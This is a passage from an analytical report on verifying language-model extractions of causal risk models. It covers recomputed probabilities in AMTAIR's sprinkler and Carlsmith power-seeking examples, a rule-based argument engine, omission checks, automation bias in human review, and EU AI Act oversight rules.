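| Compare with the author's own figures | Numbers attached to the wrong event, lost or repeated steps | Errors that cancel out, anything the author never quantified |
| Repeat the extraction | Random slips, passages with several readings | Mistakes the language model makes every time |
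| Vary the inputs | Links that do nothing or work backwards | Wrong numbers that behave sensibly |

Doing the checks in this order saves work. Comparing a model's stated total with the author's is pointless if the model's own tables imply a different total, and varying an input reveals little if that input was taken from another event. AMTAIR's two published examples contain both kinds of error.

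### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

The smaller example is easy to check by hand. In it, rain and a sprinkler each wet the grass, and people usually leave the sprinkler off when it rains. Each of the network's three arrows has a sentence supporting it in the source text, but only one of the seven probabilities the network needs has any support there. That is the 0.01 chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain, and its only support is the word "usually".

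One node description fails the same check. AMTAIR prompts the model to base descriptions directly on the text, but the sprinkler's description is "centrifugal force based CO2 droplet distribution system", which is probably a joke. An equally baseless description would be much harder to spot in a network about AI policy.

AMTAIR's network differs in only one value from the standard textbook example, which also appears in Wikipedia's article on Bayesian networks. The chance that the grass is wet with neither rain nor sprinkler is 0.01 in AMTAIR's version and 0 in the textbook's. Meyer also prints the 0.01 version as the "canonical example" in the thesis's background chapter, before describing any extraction. These comparisons don't establish how the figures got into the network.

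Recomputing the totals takes a few lines:

| Event | Calculation from the tables | Result | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler runs | 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.322 | 0.448 |
| Grass is wet | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.453 | 0.322 |

The two published totals appear to be swapped, and one of them also seems to contain a smaller error. The published figure for the sprinkler is 0.44838, close to the 0.453 that the printed table gives for wet grass. Replacing the table's 0.01 with the textbook's 0 gives exactly 0.44838 for wet grass, so the published total apparently comes from a slightly different table. A checker that ignored differences below 0.01 would find the swap but miss the outdated total.

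*AMTAIR* cites all the distributions summing to 1 as a sign that the network is coherent. That check cannot find a swap, because the "yes" and "no" figures move together. Both 0.322 + 0.678 and 0.44838 + 0.55162 equal 1, whichever node they belong to. A better quick test is to check that a node's overall probability lies between the smallest and largest rows in its table, as it must because it is a weighted average of those rows. The sprinkler's rows are 0.01 and 0.4, so a total of 0.448 is impossible, however often it rains. The wet-grass total of 0.322 passes because its rows run from 0.01 to 0.99, and only the full calculation shows that it is wrong.

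The swap does not affect anything a program computes from the tables, but AMTAIR's code takes the number displayed on each node from the listed totals, so anyone who reasons from those numbers will also get wrong answers. For example, the probability of rain and wet grass together is 0.160. Dividing this by the correct probability of wet grass, 0.453, gives a 35% chance that it rained if the grass is wet, but using the published 0.322 gives 50%.

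### Carlsmith's six premises

The larger example comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which argues that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

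| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
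| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

AMTAIR's network lists a 0.208 probability of human disempowerment, a 0.95 probability of catastrophe given disempowerment, a zero probability of catastrophe without it, and a 0.05 probability of catastrophe overall. The first three figures imply an overall probability of 0.208 × 0.95 ≈ 0.198, almost four times the listed 0.05. Two quick tests don't detect this inconsistency, because each pair of complementary probabilities sums to 1 and 0.05 lies between the two conditional probabilities, 0 and 0.95.

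Arithmetic alone shows that at least one of these numbers is wrong, but not which one. Carlsmith's own figures show that the error is the 0.208 given for disempowerment. The 0.95 is his last premise and the 0.05 is his conclusion, but the 0.208 is the product of only his first three premises, which is the probability that such systems are feasible, wanted and hard to make safe. It doesn't account for whether any AI system then seeks power. The figure should be 0.054, which gives the right total when multiplied by 0.95. A reader of the network would think Carlsmith puts the probability of humanity losing control at about one in five, when his premises imply about one in 18.

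The excerpt also treats disempowerment as certain if power-seeking reaches a sufficient scale and impossible otherwise, so the node for that scale must have the same probability as disempowerment. Correcting the 0.208 in only one place would leave a contradiction at the next level down.

### How much of the network is Carlsmith's

AMTAIR generated more than 100 probability questions for this network, but many are duplicates, so their count is a poor measure of how many probabilities the network needs. If every node has two states, a network with 23 nodes and 29 edges needs at least 59 probabilities. That minimum occurs when the edges are spread as evenly as possible, with one node with no parents, 15 with one parent and seven with two: 1 + 15 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 59. Carlsmith's six premise probabilities are therefore at most about a tenth of what the network needs. His overall estimate of 5% isn't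 an additional input, because the network's probability tables already determine the total.

The chapter prints tables for three nodes, with eight independent entries in total. One, the 0.95, is Carlsmith's. Three are zeros or ones that treat one event as following automatically from another. The other four give the chance of deploying a potentially misaligned system under different incentives and levels of deception, and none of them is among his premises.

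Some missing numbers can be calculated from figures the author gives elsewhere. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The 35% is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, whether or not the incentives are strong. He gives strong incentives a probability of 80%, and the chance in those cases is 40%, which accounts for 32 of the 35 points. The other three points must come from the 20% of cases with weak incentives, so the chance in those cases is 15%. A network built on this argument needs that number, which Carlsmith never states.

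The three-premise version also shows that a checker needs some tolerance. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter argument should be at least as probable as the longer one. But its product is 4.6%, and the longer argument's is 5.1%. Carlsmith writes that small differences are "in the noise anyway", and he is right that half a percentage point doesn't matter here. A tolerance of one percentage point would accept his figures and still reject 0.198 against 0.05. For rarer events the tolerance should be a ratio, because one percentage point is ten times a risk of 0.1%.

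The check also depends on the date of the estimate. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021 with an estimate of about 5%, then added a note in May 2022 that raised it above 10% without changing the six premises. Both totals appear in the abstract, so a program that looks for the author's conclusion could pick up either. A network that reproduced the premises perfectly would not match the later figure. It would be a correct model of what he thought in 2021 and should be labeled that way.

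### Running it again and changing the numbers

AMTAIR's prompt tells the language model that its extraction is one possible interpretation, and that several extractions of the same text show where the author's model is clear and where it is ambiguous. To compare extractions, a program first has to match nodes that have different names. *Bucknall Case Study* reports that one person's "State-Corporation_Relations" was the other's "Corporate_Power", although "Corporate_Power" appears in neither printed version. A program that compared only the exact names would count one missing node and one invented node.

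After matching, the differences worth pursuing are those that change the result. Suppose one extraction of the hospital report has an arrow from ransomware to backup failure and another does not. The estimated risk is 8.2% with the arrow and 3.4% without it, so somebody should reread the passage about how the attackers behave. If the extractions differ only in whether staff training is one node or two, the choice can wait. Running AMTAIR's ordinary code twice on the same extracted file is also a useful check. That code should always give the same answer, so any difference is a bug in the code.

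Tests that vary the inputs start with extreme values. In the sprinkler network, the probability of wet grass is 0.80 when rain is certain and 0.37 when rain is ruled out. Rain correctly makes wet grass more likely, but the source text includes the sentence "When it rains, the grass gets wet", and the network leaves the grass dry on one rainy day in five. None of the arithmetic checks would detect this mismatch. The same test also finds reversed signs. If adding staff training to the hospital's network makes an attack more likely, the table's probabilities are reversed.

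Low premises deserve the most care because the premises multiply, so a ten-point change to a low premise changes the total by a larger proportion than the same change to a high one. Raising either of Carlsmith's 40% premises to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising his 80% premise to 90% increases it by an eighth. Raising all six premises by ten percentage points (and capping the last at 100%) gives a total of 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten gives 1.6%. Carlsmith did a similar exercise with low and high estimates and got a range from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. An extracted model that includes only the 5% omits most of what he wrote about his own confidence.

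### Testing a policy estimate

These checks can be combined to examine the most policy-relevant number in *AMTAIR*. A rule requiring safety certification before deployment supposedly cuts the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. The chapter presents this as an illustration of how an evaluation might go, not as the output of a run. It rests on four inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
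|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rule | About 5% | Carlsmith, before his revision |
| Chance of deploying a misaligned system | 0.7 | The chapter credits Carlsmith, but it is not one of his premises |
| Effectiveness of certification | 80–90% | "Similar regulations in other domains", which the chapter does not name |
| The same chance under the rule | 0.1–0.2 | Meyer's estimate, based on that effectiveness |

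The 0.7 probably comes from the thesis. In footnotes to the background chapter, Meyer lists a version of the six premises that leaves out Carlsmith's 0.80 for strong incentives and includes 0.70 for "Deployment Despite Misalignment". The listed probabilities multiply to 0.045, close enough to 5% that comparing totals with a tolerance of one percentage point would not reveal the substitution. Meyer notes that several versions of Carlsmith's paper exist with slightly different estimates, which is another reason to record the version.

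If the risk is proportional to the chance of deployment, the rule lowers the risk to 0.7–1.4%, a range that includes 1.2%. But a rule that prevents 80–90% of deployments would cut the chance of deployment from 0.7 to 0.07–0.14, not 0.1–0.2, and the risk would then fall to 0.5–1.0%. The chapter's figures make sense only if "80–90% effective" means that 10–20% of misaligned systems are still deployed, regardless of how many developers would have deployed them without the rule. The network's deployment node depends on incentives and on deception by AI, but not on whether the system is misaligned, so the model doesn't contain the number the policy is meant to change.

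Carlsmith's estimate supplies only the starting level of risk, and the 76% reduction comes from the other inputs. With his later estimate of more than 10%, the same reduction would remove more than 7.6 percentage points of risk instead of 3.8, so the rule would look more than twice as valuable without any new evidence about certification.

Putting the claim back into Carlsmith's own terms is more informative because it shows which probability would have to change and by how much. He has no separate premise for deployment. The nearest is the fourth, that deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage. For the total to reach 1.2% through that premise alone, its probability would have to fall from 65% to about 15%. He gives reasons to doubt that a rule could lower it that much, since he expects developers to vary widely in caution and is pessimistic about international coordination. A certification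 rule in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to deploy. Someone who thinks the rule would work everywhere can still defend the 15%.

### A separate program that draws the conclusions

AMTAIR lets a language model write down totals that ordinary code could calculate. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work more strictly. The language model translates between English and a formal notation and answers questions. A separate program, the engine, works out what follows and gives the same result every time.

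The engine uses rules instead of probabilities. Some rules have no exceptions, and others normally hold but can fail. Chains of rules form arguments, and one argument attacks another by reaching the opposite conclusion or by showing that one of its rules does not apply. The engine accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. It rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and leaves the rest undecided. The largest of the six built-in scenarios is a lawsuit between Popov and Hayashi, two men who claimed the same baseball. Its 38 rules, 19 facts and 20 assumptions produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks. The engine accepts that each man has a legitimate claim to the ball and rejects the conclusion that Popov has possession of it.

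A user who wants to add a rule describes it in plain English, and then:

1. The language model proposes a formal version, reusing existing statements where it can.
2. Code rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to rules that don't exist. The language model gets three attempts.
3. Another call to a language model looks for mismatches between the request and the formal version. Its notes are advice and do not block anything.
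4. The user sees the proposal as a sentence and in formal notation, and accepts, refines or cancels it.
5. The engine recomputes every conclusion.

When the language model answers a question about the case, code also checks each quotation against the exact passages it gave the model. If a draft fails, the model tries once more, and if that draft fails too, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer. Users can switch off an assumption and see which conclusions would change before committing to that.

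With this division, the sprinkler's total can't be attached to the grass, because code calculates the totals. The same approach would suit Bayesian networks, and AMTAIR already includes a software library that can calculate every total from the tables. The language model should still record any total the author states, in a separate field, so that code can compare it with the calculated one. This check would have triggered a warning about the 0.198 in the Carlsmith network.

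An engine cannot check whether the translation was right, and it would calculate just as reliably from a rule that reverses the author's meaning. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may formalise the same request differently, for instance by reusing an existing statement or by creating a new one, so they show the user the exact formal version before it takes effect. That is reasonable for one rule at a time but less reassuring for a long report with hundreds of links, where the user would have to read hundreds of formal statements with equal care. They allow a language model into their public service only if it passes every test on the built-in scenarios in every repetition, but they give no error rates for documents that users bring themselves.

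### Omissions

These checks all start from what is in the model, so they are weakest at finding what is missing. Suppose an extractor turns the hospital report into the causal chain that omits the backups. Every item in the chain has a supporting passage, and the totals agree with the tables. The chain gives 3.2% and the full network 3.4%, so either would pass a comparison with the report's "about 3%". If the prompt asks for chains, every repetition will probably omit the backups too, and nobody can vary an input that the model lacks. The model passes all five checks but doesn't help anyone decide whether to improve the backups. This is a serious weakness because language models omit links more often than they invent them, as the ReCITE scores showed.

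A separate engine has the same limitation. In the baseball scenario, one rule holds that Popov's testimony normally shows that he had full control of the ball, and another cancels it because his testimony was inconsistent. Without the cancelling rule, and with no other objection in the scenario, the engine would accept that he had full control. The court's ruling is among the scenario's reference documents, but the engine does not reason over them, so a fact that nobody turned into a rule has no effect. As a partial safeguard, the tool marks a key conclusion as "absent" if the rules cannot derive it either way, but only for conclusions that somebody listed.

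The best way to find what an extracted model has left out is to trace from the text to the model. A program numbers the passages and marks each one that supports an item in the model. A person or another language model then reads the unmarked passages and looks for causes, conditions and exceptions. In Carlsmith's report, this would turn up his remark that catastrophe could also happen without all six premises, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system unintentionally or if less capable systems sought power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A network built only from the premises would match his 5% but leave these routes out. This check is slow for a long report, and a language model that overlooked a passage while extracting may overlook it again, so it makes sense to use a different one for checking.

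Tracing in either direction cannot find what the author left out, so the checker also needs a list from outside the text. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that searches for hazards under four headings: an AI system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. The framework also traces paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. A reviewer could go through the same headings and note which have no node in the extracted model. No such list will be complete. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which works for a reactor with known parts, but Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended environments. Anything the reviewer finds this way is also a claim about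 the world, and the model should label it separately from the author's claims.

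## Human review in high-stakes uses

Arithmetic can show that a risk model's numbers conflict, but a person still has to decide whether a passage supports a link and whether the finished model is good enough to act on. People can take part at several points in the pipeline, and the point they choose determines which errors they can notice.

| Form of review | Errors it catches well | Main weakness |
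|---|---|---|
| Approving the structure before anyone adds numbers | Reversed or invented links, two events under one label | A missing cause leaves no trace in the graph |
| Checking the quotation for each link | Passages that do not support the link | Nobody reads the passages that the model never cited |
| Checking a random sample | Any kind, but only within the sample | Errors outside the sample remain |
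| Extracting independently and comparing | Links that one side missed | Takes at least as long as extracting by hand |
| Building the structure and giving the machine small tasks | Invented links, because code can discard any link outside the structure | The builders' own blind spots |

Approving the structure first saves work, because each yes/no cause added to a node doubles the number of probabilities in its table. Lipizzi (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Pipelines for Validated System Model Creation*, describes this order for engineering models in defence. A language model turns specifications into a graph, and specialists correct it in Gephi, a network visualisation program, before anyone analyses it. Lipizzi's slides give no error rates, so it is unclear how many mistakes the specialists caught.

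Checking quotations breaks the review into small decisions. Cheng and colleagues recommend a table with one row per record, showing the link, the excerpt and the language model's explanation. The reviewer marks each row "accept" or "reject" and can add a comment. At two minutes a row, one reviewer would need about 51 hours to check their 1,538 records.

Sampling takes much less work, but it mainly measures errors instead of removing them. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of those records at random and finds nothing wrong. If 3% of all the records were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the collection could still contain about 46 bad records. Sampling records also doesn't measure missing links. To measure those, the reviewer has to sample pages of the source, extract the links by hand and see how many are in the model.

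Systematic reviews in medicine, which collect and combine the studies on a question, normally use independent data extraction. According to *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, the gold standard is for two people to extract the data separately, and the minimum is for someone to verify the extraction independently. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* proposes using a language model as one of the two extractors.

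Comparing a person's list of links with a language model's also gives a rough estimate of how many links both missed. Suppose a report contains 100 links, the person finds 60, the model finds 31, and 25 are on both lists. Together they have found 66. The model found 25 of the person's 60 links, or 42%, and if it found 42% of all the links, the report would contain 31 / 0.42 ≈ 74, or 8 more than the two found together. This estimate is too low because the person and the model both tend to find the obvious links. The team can still learn from it that links are missing, which it could not learn from the model's list alone.

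The approach in the bottom row of the table reverses the usual division of labour. Cheng's experts fixed the factors and links before the language model read anything, and people also built the structure of SaferAI's risk models. Causal Map describes language models as "low-level assistants" that find causal claims, and does not want a "black box" that models the whole system. Having experts set the structure takes their time at the start, and they overlook things too. Cheng and colleagues suggest considering links outside the experts' list that the model often proposes, but warn against adding a link only because a language model generated it.

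### What a perfect reviewer can fix

Most of these forms start from the machine's output, which limits what even a perfect reviewer can achieve. Suppose a language model extracts links from a report with an edge precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.31, the scores of the best model that Saklad and colleagues tested. If the report has 100 links, the model returns about 36, of which 31 are right and five or six are wrong, and its F1 is 0.45. A reviewer who deletes every wrong link and keeps every right one raises precision to 1, but recall stays at 0.31, so F1 rises only to 0.47.

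A reviewer who found two of the 69 missing links but removed none of the wrong ones would do slightly better, with an F1 of 0.48. Finding half of the missing links would raise F1 to 0.77. These figures are illustrative, because the benchmark measures precision and recall against somewhat different standards, but the gap is too large for this difference to matter much.

F1 weights every link equally, so it can understate the value of deleting a wrong one. For example, an invented link from ransomware to backup failure would more than double the hospital's estimated risk. If attackers do target the backups and the extractor missed that link, the error is just as large, but the reviewer sees no wrong link to delete.

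Reviewers need a reason to look beyond the extracted graph. Ranking its nodes by their effect on the result helps reviewers decide where to spend their time, but the ranking can't include nodes that are missing from the graph. For the most important nodes, reviewers can check the source text for causes the graph omits and for anything that prevents the event.

### Trials of AI-assisted extraction

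The best controlled evidence on checking a language model's extraction comes from systematic reviews. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing reviews: either a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, or people did all the work. Adjudicators settled the differences without knowing which method had produced which data.

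The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, reports the results for 9,341 data items from 63 studies:

| | Claude extracts, a person verifies | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted procedure also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The results are fairly strong evidence that checking a machine's draft can work as well as extracting by hand, at least for this kind of data.

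Its precision was 98.9% and its recall 89.4%, and missed items were the most frequent error. This is the same pattern as in causal extraction, though much milder. One likely reason it is milder is that systematic reviewers decide in advance what to extract, such as the number of patients and the dose. If the model misses one of these, the form has an empty field, and the reviewer can look for the value. A causal graph has no empty field for a cause that nobody thought of. A team can imitate the form by requiring the reviewer to write, for each important node, what else could cause the event and what could prevent it.

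The two procedures gave the same answer for 77.2% of the items. A team that used both would have had to settle about 2,130 differences, so independent extraction takes more work than a second pass through the source.

A smaller trial is much less informative. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* had participants extract data on emerging infectious diseases with and without a language model, in random order. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.099). Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but 20 items in all are too few to detect even a fairly high error rate.

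How well a procedure works also depends heavily on the data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) cites studies in which language models were 96.2% accurate on ten papers, 82% accurate on the characteristics of clinical trials and about 70–75% accurate on yes/no outcomes. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, which searched for studies in May 2026, found accuracy as low as 37.0% in some regulatory and clinical-trial tasks. Many of these studies used older models, and newer ones would probably do better. But a team can't assume that a review procedure that works on drug doses will work on causal claims in a policy paper.

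### Deferring to the machine

A common objection to human review is that it gives false comfort, because people defer to what a machine shows them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. In a risk model, accepting a false link is an error of commission, and overlooking a missing cause is an error of omission.

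Reviewers can defer to a system without being lazy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which explained over-reliance by how people allocate their attention. A reviewer with a long list of mostly correct links has little reason to examine each one closely. If precision is 0.85, a reviewer who accepts every link unread is right 85% of the time.

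Fluent explanations can increase over-reliance on a model. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown. *Trusting the Tool* adds, from other research, that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Reviewers can easily check a link using a quotation with its location, but not using a paragraph on why the link is plausible. The table that Cheng and colleagues recommend puts the model's explanation next to the excerpt, and in one accepted record the explanation was worded more confidently than the source. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer has judged the excerpt would be safer.

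Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the machine, for example by asking them to decide before they see its answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. A reviewer of a risk model could spend 15 minutes listing the main causes of the harm given in the source text before opening the extracted graph. Someone who has written down "the backups fail" should notice if the graph has no such node.

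Trials of doctors working with AI also cast doubt on the idea that adding a person always improves the result. *AI Consilium* summarises three. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, on patient care decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but again the trial did not show that doctors and AI together were better than AI alone.

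*AI Consilium* also cites meta-analyses, which pool many studies. On average, doctors with a language model outperformed doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the risk of publication bias was substantial. The evidence that AI helps people is therefore stronger than the evidence for the benefit of human review. Reviewers may still help, since a trial can fail to detect a real benefit. Diagnosing a patient is also a different task from comparing a link with a sentence, where the reviewer has the evidence on the page.

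A team can test its reviewers by planting errors in an extracted graph. For example, it could add ten false links and remove ten true ones without telling the reviewer which they were. If the reviewer rejects nine of the false links but notices only two of the gaps, the team learns that its review catches most invented links but misses most omissions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests of human oversight, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether it works. Planting errors needs fewer resources than most such experiments and is far more informative than a checklist that records only that somebody signed off.

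### Reviewers who disagree

Attentive reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same case. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged the same 60 test cases from a language-model application. They agreed on 83.3% of the cases, but their kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was only 0.359. One verdict accounted for most of both people's judgments, so random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about 74% of the time.

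A language model acting as judge agreed with one of the two people better than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.444), and with the other much less (0.149). A team that validated the judge against only one of them would have reached quite different conclusions depending on which person it chose.

People also make plain mistakes. In an earlier test that Gartlehner presented, Claude extracted 160 items from medical studies with 96.3% accuracy. It also found 21 minor errors (13% of the items) in the human extraction that served as the answer key. In one case, the person had apparently recorded a standard deviation of 11.1 as 1.1.

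These results weaken the case for treating one expert's verdict as the right answer, but they are a better reason to add a second reviewer than to drop human review. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors and work independently, only 9% of the errors get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and adopts it half the time, that share rises to about 20%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have finished.

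Reviewers who disagree about whether a sentence mentions backups can usually settle it by rereading the sentence, but rereading may not resolve a disagreement about what the author meant. When it doesn't, the team should keep both versions of the model instead of choosing one by vote.

### Accountability and legitimacy

Besides accuracy, people cite accountability as a reason for human review. If a hospital board rejects offline backups because of a faulty risk model, somebody has to explain the decision and accept the consequences, and a language model can do neither. Responsibility also gives a reviewer a reason to look carefully, but this works only if the reviewer has enough time and the authority to reject the risk model. Someone who has to approve 1,538 records in four hours has about nine seconds for each, and is held responsible for records that nobody could check properly in that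 time.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that policymakers may be more sceptical of language models' estimates than of human experts' estimates, even though the models may match or exceed people at some forecasting tasks. Expert judgment has an institutional standing that automated systems may lack. The researchers suggest combining the models' estimates with human oversight, more transparency and more validation.

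The case for human review is stronger for probabilities than for structure. Readers can check the source report to see whether it says that attackers target backups, so it hardly matters whether a person or a program added that link to the risk model. But they can't check whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is 1% or 5%, so they have to rely on who made the estimate and how. Experts can disclose their conflicts of interest, defend their reasoning under questioning and change their minds in public.

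Human approval can also give a language model's numbers credibility they haven't earned. If a panel of experts endorses the numbers after only a glance, readers will treat them as expert judgment. To avoid this, the experts can record their own estimates before they see the language model's, and the team can publish both. Jackson and colleagues say legitimacy also depends on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. A published risk model with a source for every link could meet that standard better than an eminent expert's unexplained figure.

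### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

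These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU product laws already cover.

Even then, most tools that extract risk models from text will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but not policy analysis or general risk modelling. The nearest entry is for AI safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. That system has a direct safety function, whereas a program that turns reports about the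 power grid into a diagram for a planning committee does not control anything.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends more on its use than on its software. The same annex covers AI that helps a court interpret facts and apply the law to them, so a tool like the one Bowers and colleagues demonstrated on the baseball lawsuit could count as high-risk if a judge used it in a real case. The annex also lists systems that assess the security risk posed by somebody who wants to enter the EU. A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider has to document that assessment.

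Where Article 14 applies, it may not change much about how people review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it is hard to enforce. Research on cognitive forcing supports their concern, since it tests changes to the task itself. A warning about automation bias does not give a reviewer more time or a reason to look for causes the system missed.

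The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more directly relevant to AI risk models, because its Measure 3.3 covers systemic risk modelling by providers of the most advanced AI models. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what they are. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it also largely leaves the method open. It would therefore be hard to identify a written standard in either set of rules that a developer had broken by relying on a lightly reviewed extracted model.

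Medicine and nuclear safety offer a starting point for such a standard. Cheng and colleagues call for at least two qualified reviewers who independently judge each record's label, the direction of the link, whether the excerpt is sufficient and the quality of the explanation. They also want researchers to publish how often the reviewers agreed and how many records they accepted. This resembles duplicate extraction in systematic reviews and the two-person rule in Article 14. A standard for AI risk models would need an extra step, because two people who check the same list of records can both overlook what is missing from it.

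### Exploring a risk and setting a threshold

How much review a risk model needs depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model may be adequate for one purpose but not another. Setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to prioritise safeguards or find the main uncertainties.

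In the hospital example, suppose the extracted model misses the arrow from ransomware to backup failure and so gives a risk of 3.4% instead of the correct 8.2%. If the hospital is deciding whether to spend $100,000 a year on offline backups, the mistake doesn't change the right choice, because the backups save about $114,000 a year in the faulty model and about $594,000 in the correct one (assuming they cut the chance of backup failure to 0.01 in both). But if the board's rule is to reject any system with a risk above 5%, the faulty model leads it to approve a system it should have rejected.

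Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Extraction can lower the estimate further by missing causes of harm, but it can also raise it by missing safeguards, so adding a margin is not enough to correct for omissions.

The following levels of review seem proportionate:

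| Use | Cost of an error | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an overview of a debate | A misleading diagram, which readers can compare with the sources | Check the surprising links and a random sample |
| Choosing between safeguards | Money or time spent on the wrong one | Approve the structure first, and list the main causes before seeing the graph |
| Showing that a risk is below a threshold, or approving deployment | Serious harm that the model was supposed to prevent | Extract independently, plant errors, use upper-bound probabilities and name a person who can refuse approval |

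For the uses in the bottom row, it also matters who employs the reviewer. Jackson and colleagues note that AI developers have strong commercial reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks. Some workshop participants proposed that developers produce the baseline risk models and that outside evaluators validate, challenge or extend them with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer's model. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research, since developers who choose their own evaluators may choose lenient ones.

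Outside reviewers need enough information to do more than read the finished graph. The workshop participants thought that sharing a model's structure may often be more useful than sharing its exact parameters, which can be more sensitive and less applicable elsewhere. They favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. With an extracted model, the developer could publish the graph and its public sources so that anyone could look for missing causes, and give the details that might help an attacker only to the evaluators.

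Approval should also lapse when the evidence changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for them and the level of confidence, so that maintainers can see which ones new information has undermined. The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update, but participants generally agreed that a fixed calendar is not enough. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a new evaluation result could trigger a review. A revised edition of the source should also trigger a review of any model extracted from it. For example, a reviewer who checked only Carlsmith's six premises would have missed the later note that raised his overall estimate.
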